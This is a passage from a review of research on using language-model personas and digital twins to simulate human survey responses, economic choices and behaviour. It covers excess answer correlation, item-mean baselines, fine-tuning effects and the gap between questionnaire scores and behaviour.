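With these personas, Qwen's cross-issue correlation on the ten-day survey was 1.10 times the human level, its reliability was 95% of the human level, and only 7.4% of answers changed sides. Bang and colleagues also measured the distance between the full set of simulated correlations and the full human set, comparing all persona types at 90% of human reliability so that none could gain from randomness. The new personas had the smallest distance in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. For Qwen on the ten-day survey, the distance was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real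 people. The advantage was small for Gemma on a survey about federal spending, where the distance was 0.54 compared with 0.60 for the best alternative.

At least part of the gain came from the content of the hidden traits, since replacing them with hobbies and daily routines raised Qwen's error in the main configuration from 1.68 to 2.10. Most of the gain came from the deviations on specific issues, and removing them raised the error in both models. The link between engagement and deviations, the part closest to Converse's theory, slightly increased the correlation error on this survey but made answers more reliable. Most of Qwen's improvement didn't require the model to read the traits, because shifting its answer probabilities directly by the same random deviations gave an error of 1.74. The same shift hardly helped Gemma, so its improvement depended on the model turning the description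 into answers.

The method also requires naming every issue in advance. When the researchers stated deviations on only three of the five issues, Qwen's correlations involving the other two stayed at 1.53 times the human level, about the same as with demographics alone. GPT-6.1 Sol applied each stated deviation to every question on that issue, which made answers within an issue too uniform. Its new personas were better than the alternatives when calibrated to toplines, but worse when calibrated within parties. Reactions to news-style messages remained several times too strong in both open models.

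Because the deviations are random, the method can't show which real Democrats are conservative on taxes, or why. It makes the structure of the simulated public's opinions more realistic, but it doesn't make any persona a better match for a particular person. All three surveys were also American and political, with party as the main divide.

### Questionnaires about work

The two audits by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė show that excessive coherence also occurs outside politics. Their questionnaires, answered by 263 employees, cover performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They have 12 subscales, each meant to measure something distinct, such as vigour or dedication.

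In the October 2026 audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that items correlated at 0.36 on average in the median text-generating model, compared with 0.22 among the employees. The largest component explained 49% of the variance in the median model and 28% among people. The August audit of 37 models tested whether the subscales stayed distinct by comparing correlations between two subscales with those within them. By the usual threshold, 33% of the subscale pairs were too similar to tell apart in the human data, compared with an average of 67% in the models.

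Such excess correlation inflates reliability statistics such as Cronbach's alpha, the standard measure of whether the items in a scale belong together. For a scale of six equally variable items, alpha is 0.80 if the items all correlate at 0.4 and 0.90 if they all correlate at 0.6. Researchers normally take a higher alpha as a good sign, so one who tested a new questionnaire on simulated respondents could wrongly conclude that it was ready for use. The median model's subscales had an alpha of 0.88, compared with 0.81 among the employees.

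Factor analysis groups items by how they correlate, and a common score compares two groupings, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged 0.86 on the engagement questionnaire, usually considered a fair match, but randomly shuffling the item labels still gave 0.76 because there are many ways to line up the groups. Ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. The gap was much wider for the work performance items, with an average of 0.83 against 0.37 after shuffling, so the models do reproduce some real structure.

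The simulated answers also showed relationships that the employees' answers do not support. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose seven chains in which one attitude might affect another through a third, none of which had a significant effect among the employees. Four of the seven had a significant effect in the pooled simulated data. Someone exploring such data for new theories could easily have found one of these unsupported effects.

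The August audit also trained classifiers to tell simulated respondents from real ones. It scored the classifiers by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen simulated respondent as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. AUC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The median over the 37 models was 0.992, and the lowest was 0.966.

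This near-perfect separation probably comes more from the models' narrow use of the scale than from unrealistic correlations. In the October audit, the median model chose an end of the scale for 3% of answers, while people did so for 27%. When the researchers removed the correlations altogether by drawing every answer independently from the human distribution for that item, the classifiers reached only 0.68.

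A Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model that reproduces each item's answer shares and the correlations between items, did much better than the language models, and the classifiers could not tell its simulated respondents from real ones. But it had been fitted to the same employees it was compared with. In a fairer test, a copula fitted to 163 employees and used to simulate the other 100 scored 0.82 on the audits' combined measure of similarity, about the same as the best language model at 0.81. The copula needs human answers to the same questionnaire, so it can't replace a survey that nobody has run, but where such answers exist, the language models added little.

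The October audit also tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for every point on the scale instead of writing an answer. Drawing each answer separately from these probabilities brought the item distributions close to the human ones, but weakened the match with the human pattern of correlations in all 14 models. When answers are drawn independently, only the profile can link two items. A regression using the same profile predicted people's answers only 1.0% better than other employees' answer frequencies did, so most of the link between one person's answers must come from differences the profile doesn't record.

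## Comparisons with the same person's own answers

A short profile may leave out most of what makes one person answer differently from another, so digital twins give the model more information. Each twin draws on a single person's records, such as an interview transcript or hundreds of survey answers, and researchers score it against that person's answers to other questions. This is a stricter test than comparing populations. A simulation that produced a perfect set of questionnaires but matched each one to the wrong person would get the toplines and cross-issue correlations exactly right, but it would be useless as a set of digital twins.

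### Twins built from two-hour interviews

The best-known favourable result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives, work, health, money and politics. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so that the researchers could measure test-retest reliability. To make each twin, the researchers put the participant's interview transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

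In the first version of the paper, the twins matched people's GSS answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) puts the same ratio at about 70% for personas with only demographics. Because both figures are ratios, 85% does not mean the twins got 85% of the answers right.

The paper now has a new title, a newer model (Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o) and additional twins built from survey answers. Park and colleagues also removed 27 GSS questions that the interviewer had practically asked already, such as how much education the participant's parents had. The table shows how often each method's answer exactly matched the person's on the remaining 150 questions.

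| Source of the answer | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Twin with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Twin with demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

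With GPT-4o, the interview twins' accuracy on these questions is 83% of people's consistency with their own answers. With Opus 5.5 it is 88%, so the original 85% has held up reasonably well. Restoring the 27 removed questions would raise the Opus twins' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

The ratio is hard to interpret without the second row of the table. Giving everyone the most common answer requires no knowledge of any individual, but it already achieves 0.75 of human consistency (59.3 divided by 79.5). A more informative scale would run from 59.3% to 79.5%. On that scale, the demographic twins cover only about a twentieth of the distance, the interview twins half, and the combined twins two-thirds.

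Part of the gain came from answers that people had already revealed in their interviews. Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check 200 transcripts, and it judged that people had stated the answer to 10.5% of the GSS questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. As an example of an implied answer, someone who has been on disability benefits for 17 years presumably has no supervisor at work. The transcripts covered facts about people's lives much better than their political attitudes. Even on questions that the transcript did not cover, the interview twins were about five points more accurate than the demographic ones. In an exploratory test, deleting 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only to 67.1%, so a much shorter interview might do nearly as well.

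No twin predicted people's choices in the economic games more closely than the sample average did, and adding interviews and surveys did not improve on demographics alone. The transcripts offered a basis for guessing how someone would play in only 5.5% of cases.

Park and two co-authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, so they have a financial interest in the results. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

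### Familiar people, new questions

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes the largest public resource for building twins, a dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions on demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences, collected over four waves. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from this dataset had an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 of human test-retest accuracy, which looks similar to the interview result.

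In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects that included hiring algorithms, luxury goods, privacy and misinformation. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions using about 128,000 characters of that person's earlier answers.

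The researchers scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. For accuracy, they divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1, so missing by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. They calculated the correlation across people, separately for each outcome, to show whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

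| Persona | Average accuracy | Average correlation within an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy by only 0.014 over no persona at all, and its advantage over 14 demographic facts was not statistically significant. It did more for the correlation, but 0.197 is still weak. (The correlation without a persona is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to those differences.)

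A persona can help a model capture differences between people without bringing its answers closer to theirs. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

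Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its temperature at zero. They also trained XGBoost, an ordinary machine-learning model, on the same personal records and other participants' answers to the new question. Even with training data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29, which suggests that the records contain little information about how people will answer these questions.

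That comparison also provides the strongest evidence in the twins' favour. Without seeing anyone's answers to the new question, they ranked people about as well as the XGBoost model did after training on about 180 people, and they were about as accurate as the model was after training on about 75. The twins are therefore of some use to a researcher who has no data yet and only needs a rough idea of who will respond more favourably.

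### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five. They had not preregistered hypotheses about these patterns, so the five are best treated as possibilities to test in other data.

One is insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins differ too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A second is stereotyping. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from the demographic twins' answers, but by 0.252 from the real people's. Peng and colleagues infer that the model relied on the demographics and made little use of the other information.

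The distances alone are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they seem, because people answer inconsistently. On a similar measure, the Twin-2K-500 participants' own answers on two occasions were about 0.18 apart, so even a second set of answers from the real person would have been further away than the demographic twin's were. Removing hundreds of answers from the persona hardly changed its accuracy, which is more convincing evidence of stereotyping.

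The twins were also more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. The researchers call this uneven accuracy "representation bias".

The fourth distortion is ideological bias. Compared with the answers of the people they represented, the twins' answers rated others as fairer and more trustworthy, and expressed more willingness to pay taxes for better health care and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. A company that asked the twins about a new AI product would probably get overly favorable answers.

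The last is hyper-rationality. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly when people got them wrong, and they did not reproduce some well-known quirks of human choice. One is the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4.1's training data described the classic experiment. If so, replicating famous studies is a poor way to validate a twin.

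### Predicting the average answer for everybody

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why a twin can score well on accuracy while capturing so little about the person. They split an answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. A prediction that gets the item mean right can be close to the person's answer even if it misses the deviation completely.

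In a made-up example, Ana and Ben rate their trust in doctors and in politicians from 0 to 10. The first method predicts the average answer for both of them. The second predicts the differences between their answers exactly, but every prediction is off by two points in the same direction.

| | Real answer | Average for everybody | Right differences, wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, doctors | 9 | 8 | 7 |
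| Ben, doctors | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Ana, politicians | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben, politicians | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| **Accuracy** | | **90%** | **80%** |
| **Shows who trusts more** | | **Never** | **Always** |

The method that uses no information about Ana or Ben has the higher accuracy. Its predictions also correlate well with Ana's answers across questions because Ana, like the average person, trusts doctors more than politicians. Only a score calculated on deviations from the average answers, or separately for each question, shows that the method doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben.

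Ahn and colleagues applied this test to predictions from four public datasets. For the baseline, they predicted each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question. They also measured the share of the variance in people's deviations that the model's predictions explained.

| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variance in deviations explained |
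|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies, a fine-tuned Qwen model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The average answer was more accurate in all four datasets, including the third, which consists of the GPT-3 predictions with which Argyle and colleagues started this line of research. The accuracy formulas differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row. The first two datasets share participants, so the four are not fully independent.

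The models did use the personas a little. When Ahn and colleagues swapped the predictions among participants in the 19 new studies, the variance explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero. The percentages are low partly because explained variance is the square of the correlation. An explained variance of 4.4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.21, which is the same weak relationship that Peng and colleagues had found.

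The baseline is useful for validation, where the human answers exist anyway, because it shows how much of an accuracy score requires any knowledge of the individual. It is less suitable as an alternative to a twin, because it needs human answers to the question that the researcher wants to simulate, and anyone who had those would have less need of a twin. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favoured simulated respondents. Six of these compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported this baseline.

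### How much of a person's deviation is predictable

A low score could mean that people answer partly at random, in which case no twin could do much better. Researchers can check this with Twin-2K-500 because its participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used 49 of these questions to separate the stable part of each deviation, which appears both times, from noise.

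They found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, which is the most that any predictor could explain. The twins explained 5.3%, less than a tenth of that. Most of the variance the twins did not explain therefore came from lasting features of the person, not noise.

The stable part has two components. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, and this general tendency accounted for 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The other 54.8 were specific to the question. Ana and Ben are an extreme case, because they have the same average rating, 5.5, and differ only in which group each of them trusts. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only about a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so much of it is predictable.

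The twins' success also depended heavily on the subject. On ten questions about support for government policies, the question-specific variation they recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, it amounted to 0.4%, although people's answers contained nearly as much stable, question-specific variation there. A record that includes party and ideology helps predict a person's view of a policy, but it may not help predict many other attitudes that the person holds just as consistently.

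Ahn and colleagues could not tell from this comparison whether the records lacked the information or the model failed to use it. Another of their results suggests both. A simple regression, trained on the same records and on other participants' answers to the target question, explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much as the twins did. So the records held more information than the model extracted, at least for a method that could learn from other people's answers. But the regression still explained only a quarter of the stable part, which suggests that the records also lacked some of the information.

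In the 19 new studies, longer personas increased the variance explained, but only from 0.1% without a persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record.

### Fine-tuning and the spread of answers

Twins differ too little from one another, and training the model on real answers might correct this. Ahn and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models with their untuned versions. Peng and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers before testing it on the new studies, and Toubia had trained GPT-4.1-mini on the records of 500 people.

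In the new studies, fine-tuning raised the typical spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But recovery of the question-specific part fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points, where a point is 1% of the variance in deviations. In Twin-2K-500, recovery fell from 5.67 to 0.52 points.

Both results can be true because a twin can differ from the others in the wrong direction. If Ana trusts doctors and Ben doesn't, but the model gives their twins the opposite views, the spread of answers will be right and both predictions will be worse than predicting the average answer for each person. The fine-tuned models also got the averages wrong. In the new studies, the typical gap between simulated and human averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

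A model fine-tuned on 170 studies from the social science collection explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 that it had not seen. GPT-4o-mini, a different model without this training, explained 1.5% and 1.8% respectively. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned about the particular questions in its training data, and little of that carried over to new ones.

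The fine-tuning test by Park and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on interviews, survey records and other participants' answers to the same GSS questions it was later tested on. Its accuracy for people outside the training data rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in their study. This training requires a human survey containing the target questions, so it can fill gaps in existing data but is little help with questions nobody has asked.

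### Whether the 85% figure conflicts with these results

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the scores measure different things. The 85% is the rate of exact matches divided by people's consistency with their own earlier answers, so predicting a popular answer for everybody can score well. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed Toubia's accuracy test, the twins reached 89.0% of human test-retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer reached 92.6%. A score in that range doesn't by itself show that a twin captures anything specific to its person. The correlation of 0.197 compares people within one question, so it gives no credit for popular answers.

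The economic games played by the interview participants show how much the choice of correlation matters:

| | Across one person's five games | Across people within each game |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic twins | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Interview twins | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| The person, two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The first column mostly measures whether twins predict which games lead people to hand over more money. The second measures whether they identify the more generous players, which neither kind of twin did well. Which kind of twin scores better also depends on the column.

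But the scores don't explain everything. On the GSS, the interview twins beat the most common answer by ten points, while the models in all four other datasets did worse than the average answer. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across people within each question. For questions with ordered answers, these were 0.57 for the interview twins and 0.64 for the combined ones, compared with 0.76 for people's own answers two weeks later. These correlations are estimated for the opinions underlying the answers. Such estimates are usually higher than ordinary correlations, but that is unlikely to account for the whole difference from 0.197.

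Park and colleagues also repeated some of the tests for distortion. Their demographic twins agreed with a twin that had no personal information 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, as Peng and colleagues would have predicted. The combined twins agreed more often with the real person (73%) than with the twin that had no personal information (64%). On seven of eight statistical distortions, including compressed spread and exaggerated correlations between opinions, the combined twins closed roughly half of the gap between demographic twins and people. The eighth, hyper-rationality in the economic games, did not improve.

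The newer model only partly explains the better results, because GPT-4o's interview twins also beat the most common answer, by about six points. A more likely reason is that the records and the questions covered similar topics. The GSS and the interviewer both asked about work, family, religion and politics, and the survey twins received the person's other GSS answers. But the 19 new studies asked about topics that a personality test or a set of puzzles may not cover, such as whether someone would share a particular article.

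The economic games support this explanation, because they used the same people, transcripts and model as the GSS but gave a different result. Compared with demographics, the interview raised the twins' accuracy by nine points on the GSS but did not raise it in the games.

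## Experiments on choices, tasks and long conversations

In the economic games, no digital twin predicted people's decisions better than the sample average did. Researchers have also tested personas in other decisions, writing tasks and conversations. In these experiments, a persona often changes what the model does less than it changes the model's questionnaire answers.

### A game about outguessing another player

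In one game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the game, described in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, to show how many steps ahead people think. Asking for 20 requires no thought about the other player. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

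Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students in Tel Aviv play for real money. Another 72 students played a second version, which also paid the bonus to a player who asked for 20 when the other asked for 11.

| Request | Steps of reasoning | Students, original game | Students, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% |
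| 11 to 16 | 4 to 9, or a guess | 20% | 7% |

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) gave the original game to eight models, 1,000 times each. The advanced models mostly answered 19 or 20, two or three steps short of 17, the students' most common request. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its answers varied more than the students'. None of the eight models' distributions of answers matched the human one.

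Gao and colleagues recruited 143 Americans to play the game and added the players' gender, age, race, employment, marital status, income, education and religion to the prompts. These personas did not make the models' choices more varied or more human-like. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also played the second version exactly as they had played the first, although the new rule had a large effect on people.

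A model that nearly always gives the same answer can still look good in a test where people favour that answer too. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) found that GPT-4o without a persona asked for 19 in 87% of runs of the original game. They compared its answers with the students' using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows when a simulation gives little probability to choices that people often make. The divergence was 2.7 in the original game but only 0.95 in the second version, where the students also favoured 19.

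Gao and colleagues chose this game partly because it is not very well known. The models almost always failed to recite its rules when asked, but they correctly recited the rules of a classic game that tests the same kind of reasoning in 75% to 100% of attempts. Earlier reports of human-like play in classic games may therefore reflect text about those games in the models' training data.

### Personas that describe how someone decides

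Manning and Horton had much more success with personas that described strategic reasoning. They wrote ten prompts, most of which told GPT-4o how many steps ahead it usually thinks, and found the mixture of the ten that best matched the 108 students. This reduced the distance in the original game from 2.7 to 0.3. Without refitting, the same mixture reduced the distance in the second version from 0.95 to 0.28.

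Two other sets of personas went through the same procedure. The best mixture of historical figures, which was 89% Julius Caesar, had a distance of 2.16 in the original game, and the best of the Myers-Briggs personality types had a distance of 2.36. In the second version, both did worse than no persona.

For a larger test, Manning and Horton varied the rules to define 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 of them at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the reasoning personas gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as GPT-4o did without a persona, and 1.38 times as much as the standard prediction of game theory.

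These results show that a prompt can carry over to games that nobody has played before, but the conditions were favourable. All the games were related to the original, economists already had a theory of how people play it, and the mixture came from human data. Both authors also have a financial interest in the company Expected Parrot, whose site hosts their simulated players. The failure of the demographic personas is not very surprising, since religion and marital status are weak predictors of how many steps ahead a person will think, while the reasoning personas are close to instructions for how to play.

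### Imagined purchases

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, tested ten models on a more ordinary decision, buying instant noodles. In an unpublished survey from 2010, 52 South Koreans in their twenties imagined a weekly shopping trip under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free third pack. They said whether they would buy any noodles, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs. The personas included each respondent's demographics, weekly noodle purchases and attitudes to shopping.

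The models did best on brands. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's brand shares were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18 points for a baseline that ignored the promotion and always predicted the overall human shares. But the prompt stated how strongly each respondent preferred each brand, so the model had to predict only how a promotion would change a known preference.

The table shows how far some predictions were from the human answers on quantity. The last column gives the Wasserstein distance in packs.

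| Prediction | Error in the average number of packs | Distance between the distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers pooled over all promotions | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Everybody buys the human average for that promotion | 0 | 2.67 |

No model beat the pooled human answers in either column. The last row shows that a simulation can get every average exactly right and still have the wrong distribution.

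Moon and colleagues conclude that the models' answers varied too little. That fits Qwen3-VL-8B well, because its average was fairly close while its distribution was not. It fits Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 less well, because each model's error in the average is almost equal to its error in the distribution. That would also happen if the simulated pack purchases had the right spread but were consistently too high or too low.

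The pooled answers are a hard baseline to beat here because the promotions had little effect on people's answers. Respondents said they would buy noodles about 95% of the time, and four of the models gave that answer every time. The survey was also small, and it recorded what people said they would buy rather than actual purchases.

The format of the persona also mattered. Across all models and outcomes, the correlation between simulated and human differences among promotions averaged 0.72 when the persona was a short description and 0.80 when it listed the same facts in labelled fields.

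### Predicting the effect of a treatment

Many experiments estimate an average treatment effect, the difference in the average outcome between people who receive a treatment, such as a persuasive message, and people who do not. A simulation can get this difference right even when its averages for both groups are wrong. Suppose 40% of people support a policy after a plain message and 48% after a persuasive one. A simulation that gives 60% and 69% is about 20 points too high for both groups, but it estimates an effect of nine points when the true effect is eight.

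Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) tested this use in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Moon and colleagues cite it as evidence that simulations can approximate treatment effects for groups. Manning and Horton list it among studies in which models' answers were remarkably similar to people's, even for experiments that had not appeared in the training data. This evidence in favour of simulation is important because a researcher with ten possible messages and money to test three mainly needs to know which are likely to work best. It is compatible with the large errors in toplines, since an error that affects both conditions equally cancels out when the two are compared.

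But errors do not always cancel out. The new rule in the money request game raised the share of students asking for 19 from 12% to 47%, but it did not change GPT-4's choices. In the noodle survey, three models tended to buy more often under the promotions that made people buy less often. Even a correct average effect doesn't show who responds to the treatment, which a company needs to know before it sends different messages to different customers.

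### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

Researchers sometimes check a persona prompt by giving the model a personality questionnaire. If a persona described as agreeable scores high on agreeableness, the prompt seems to have worked. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a persona also behaves agreeably.

They used 12 instruction-tuned models and two kinds of persona, each written in three ways. One was agreeable, which in people goes with giving in to others. The other was high in self-regulation, or self-control, which in people goes with taking fewer risks. Each persona faced a matching task:

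- **Giving in:** The model answered a moral dilemma with no correct answer. It then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion, and the researchers recorded whether it switched.
- **Risk-taking:** The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones cost points.

Han and colleagues then tried to predict from the scores whether a prompt had contained the persona. In the table, a coefficient of 0 means the score does not help predict this. A coefficient of 3.6 means raising the score by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 37.

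| Persona | Score | Coefficient, over three ways of writing the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Agreeableness questionnaire | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Giving in to the user | -0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-regulation questionnaire | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | -0.14 to 0.20 |

The personas showed up in questionnaire answers but mostly not in behaviour. The self-regulated persona also had the side effect of lowering questionnaire scores for agreeableness and openness.

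People's behaviour doesn't follow their personality scores closely either. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than 0.20. A realistic agreeable persona might therefore give in only slightly more often than an average one. Han and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to human participants, so they could compare the direction of the effects with that in people, but not the size.

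In their follow-up, Kocielnik and colleagues replaced questions about broad traits with questions about the exact behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. Across tasks on risk, honesty and giving in, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, which is within the human range. Averages for individual models, which also included a test of implicit bias, ranged from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to -0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

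These correlations came from conversations where the questionnaire answers were still in the prompt when the task began. When the task took place in a separate conversation, the correlation disappeared for giving in but remained for some other behaviour. Adding a persona made the questionnaire answers more consistent across conversations but did not make behaviour match them. *ActTraitBench* (2026) found a similar gap in 12 of 14 models, whose behaviour was further from the assigned persona than their questionnaire answers were.

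The wording of a persona may explain some of these failures. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a finding that the story around a task explains several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona does. The persona effects that persisted when the story changed came from descriptions with words that corresponded to actions. This fits the money request game, where "thinks two steps ahead" implies a particular choice but "Julius Caesar" does not.

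### Expert personas

Many users give a model a professional role, such as doctor or engineer, hoping for better answers. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, review earlier tests of whether this improves accuracy. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that the effects on multiple-choice questions were small and hard to predict. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that expert personas lowered performance on tasks that required retrieving knowledge but improved it on some other kinds of task. Telling a model that it is a physicist therefore does not reliably make its answers about physics more accurate.

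Ji and colleagues studied longer pieces of work, using real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They wrote each request in two versions, identical except that only one included the role. One example asked for a hospital guideline on heart failure, with or without the role of cardiologist. They added rules that a program could check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase. A language model scored most other qualities, using the same checklist for both versions.

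The table shows how the persona changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points.

| Model | Following the rules | Expert depth | Correct subject matter | Avoiding unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | -28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 | -0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | -20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -17.0 | -0.2 | -4.6 | -1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | -29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 | -1.6 |
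| Llama-3.3-70B | -30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 | -0.8 |

With a persona, all eight models scored 17 to 30 points lower on following the rules. Seven showed more expert depth (attention to priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases), and longer answers did not fully explain the gain. A persona may therefore suit a user who wants a thoughtful draft, but probably not one whose software needs an exact format.

The evidence on unsupported details is much weaker. Ji and colleagues conclude that personas lead models to add more unsupported specifics, such as studies, statistics and quotations. Six of the eight models got worse, but by 2.5 points at most, and the other two improved slightly. The scorers also did not look anything up, so a detail they counted as unsupported may have been true.

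These personas had a different purpose from those in a silicon sample. The study shows how a role changes a model's work, but it can't show how well the model imitates the profession, because nobody compared the cardiologist persona's guideline with one by a real cardiologist.

### One persona across surveys, essays and chats

A simulated person who answers a survey as an introvert should also sound like one in an essay. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) tested this kind of consistency in five open models. Each persona was defined by a mood (happy or sad), one of six occupations, a combination of five personality traits, or a position on economic and social policy. As each persona, the models filled in questionnaires, wrote an 800-word personal story and 20 Facebook updates, answered single questions about topics such as work and music, and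 took part in a short chat.

GPT-4o labelled the open-ended texts, for example as happy or sad. Reusens and colleagues then measured consistency by entropy. With pₓ as the share of texts that received label x, and n possible labels, the score is

−Σ pₓ log pₓ / log n.

The score is 0 if all ten texts count as happy, 0.47 if nine count as happy and one as sad, and 1 if they split evenly, so lower scores mean more consistency. A text that shows neither quality counts partly towards each label, which raises the score.

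| Assigned persona | Entropy on the assigned quality, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.00 to 0.26 |
| Occupation | 0.21 to 0.42 |
| Personality | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Political position | 0.36 to 0.70 |

Political personas seem the least stable, but part of this comes from the scoring. A reply about favourite music often reveals nothing about the speaker's politics, and the measure counts such a reply as inconsistent. Real conservatives and socialists would also lose points on such a question.

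Entropy also doesn't measure whether the label matches the assigned quality. A model that ignored the word "sad" and always sounded happy would get the best score, 0. Reusens and colleagues therefore checked the labels separately and found that models mostly expressed the assigned quality but had trouble with unflattering traits such as antagonism and low conscientiousness.

This difficulty probably explains why, in all five models, personas with only an occupation showed a more consistent personality than personas with an assigned personality did. A model given only an occupation can keep its usual pleasant and conscientious manner, while many of the assigned personalities required the opposite. High consistency can thus come from the model's defaults rather than from the persona, and a researcher needs the no-persona control to distinguish the two.

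### Drift over many turns

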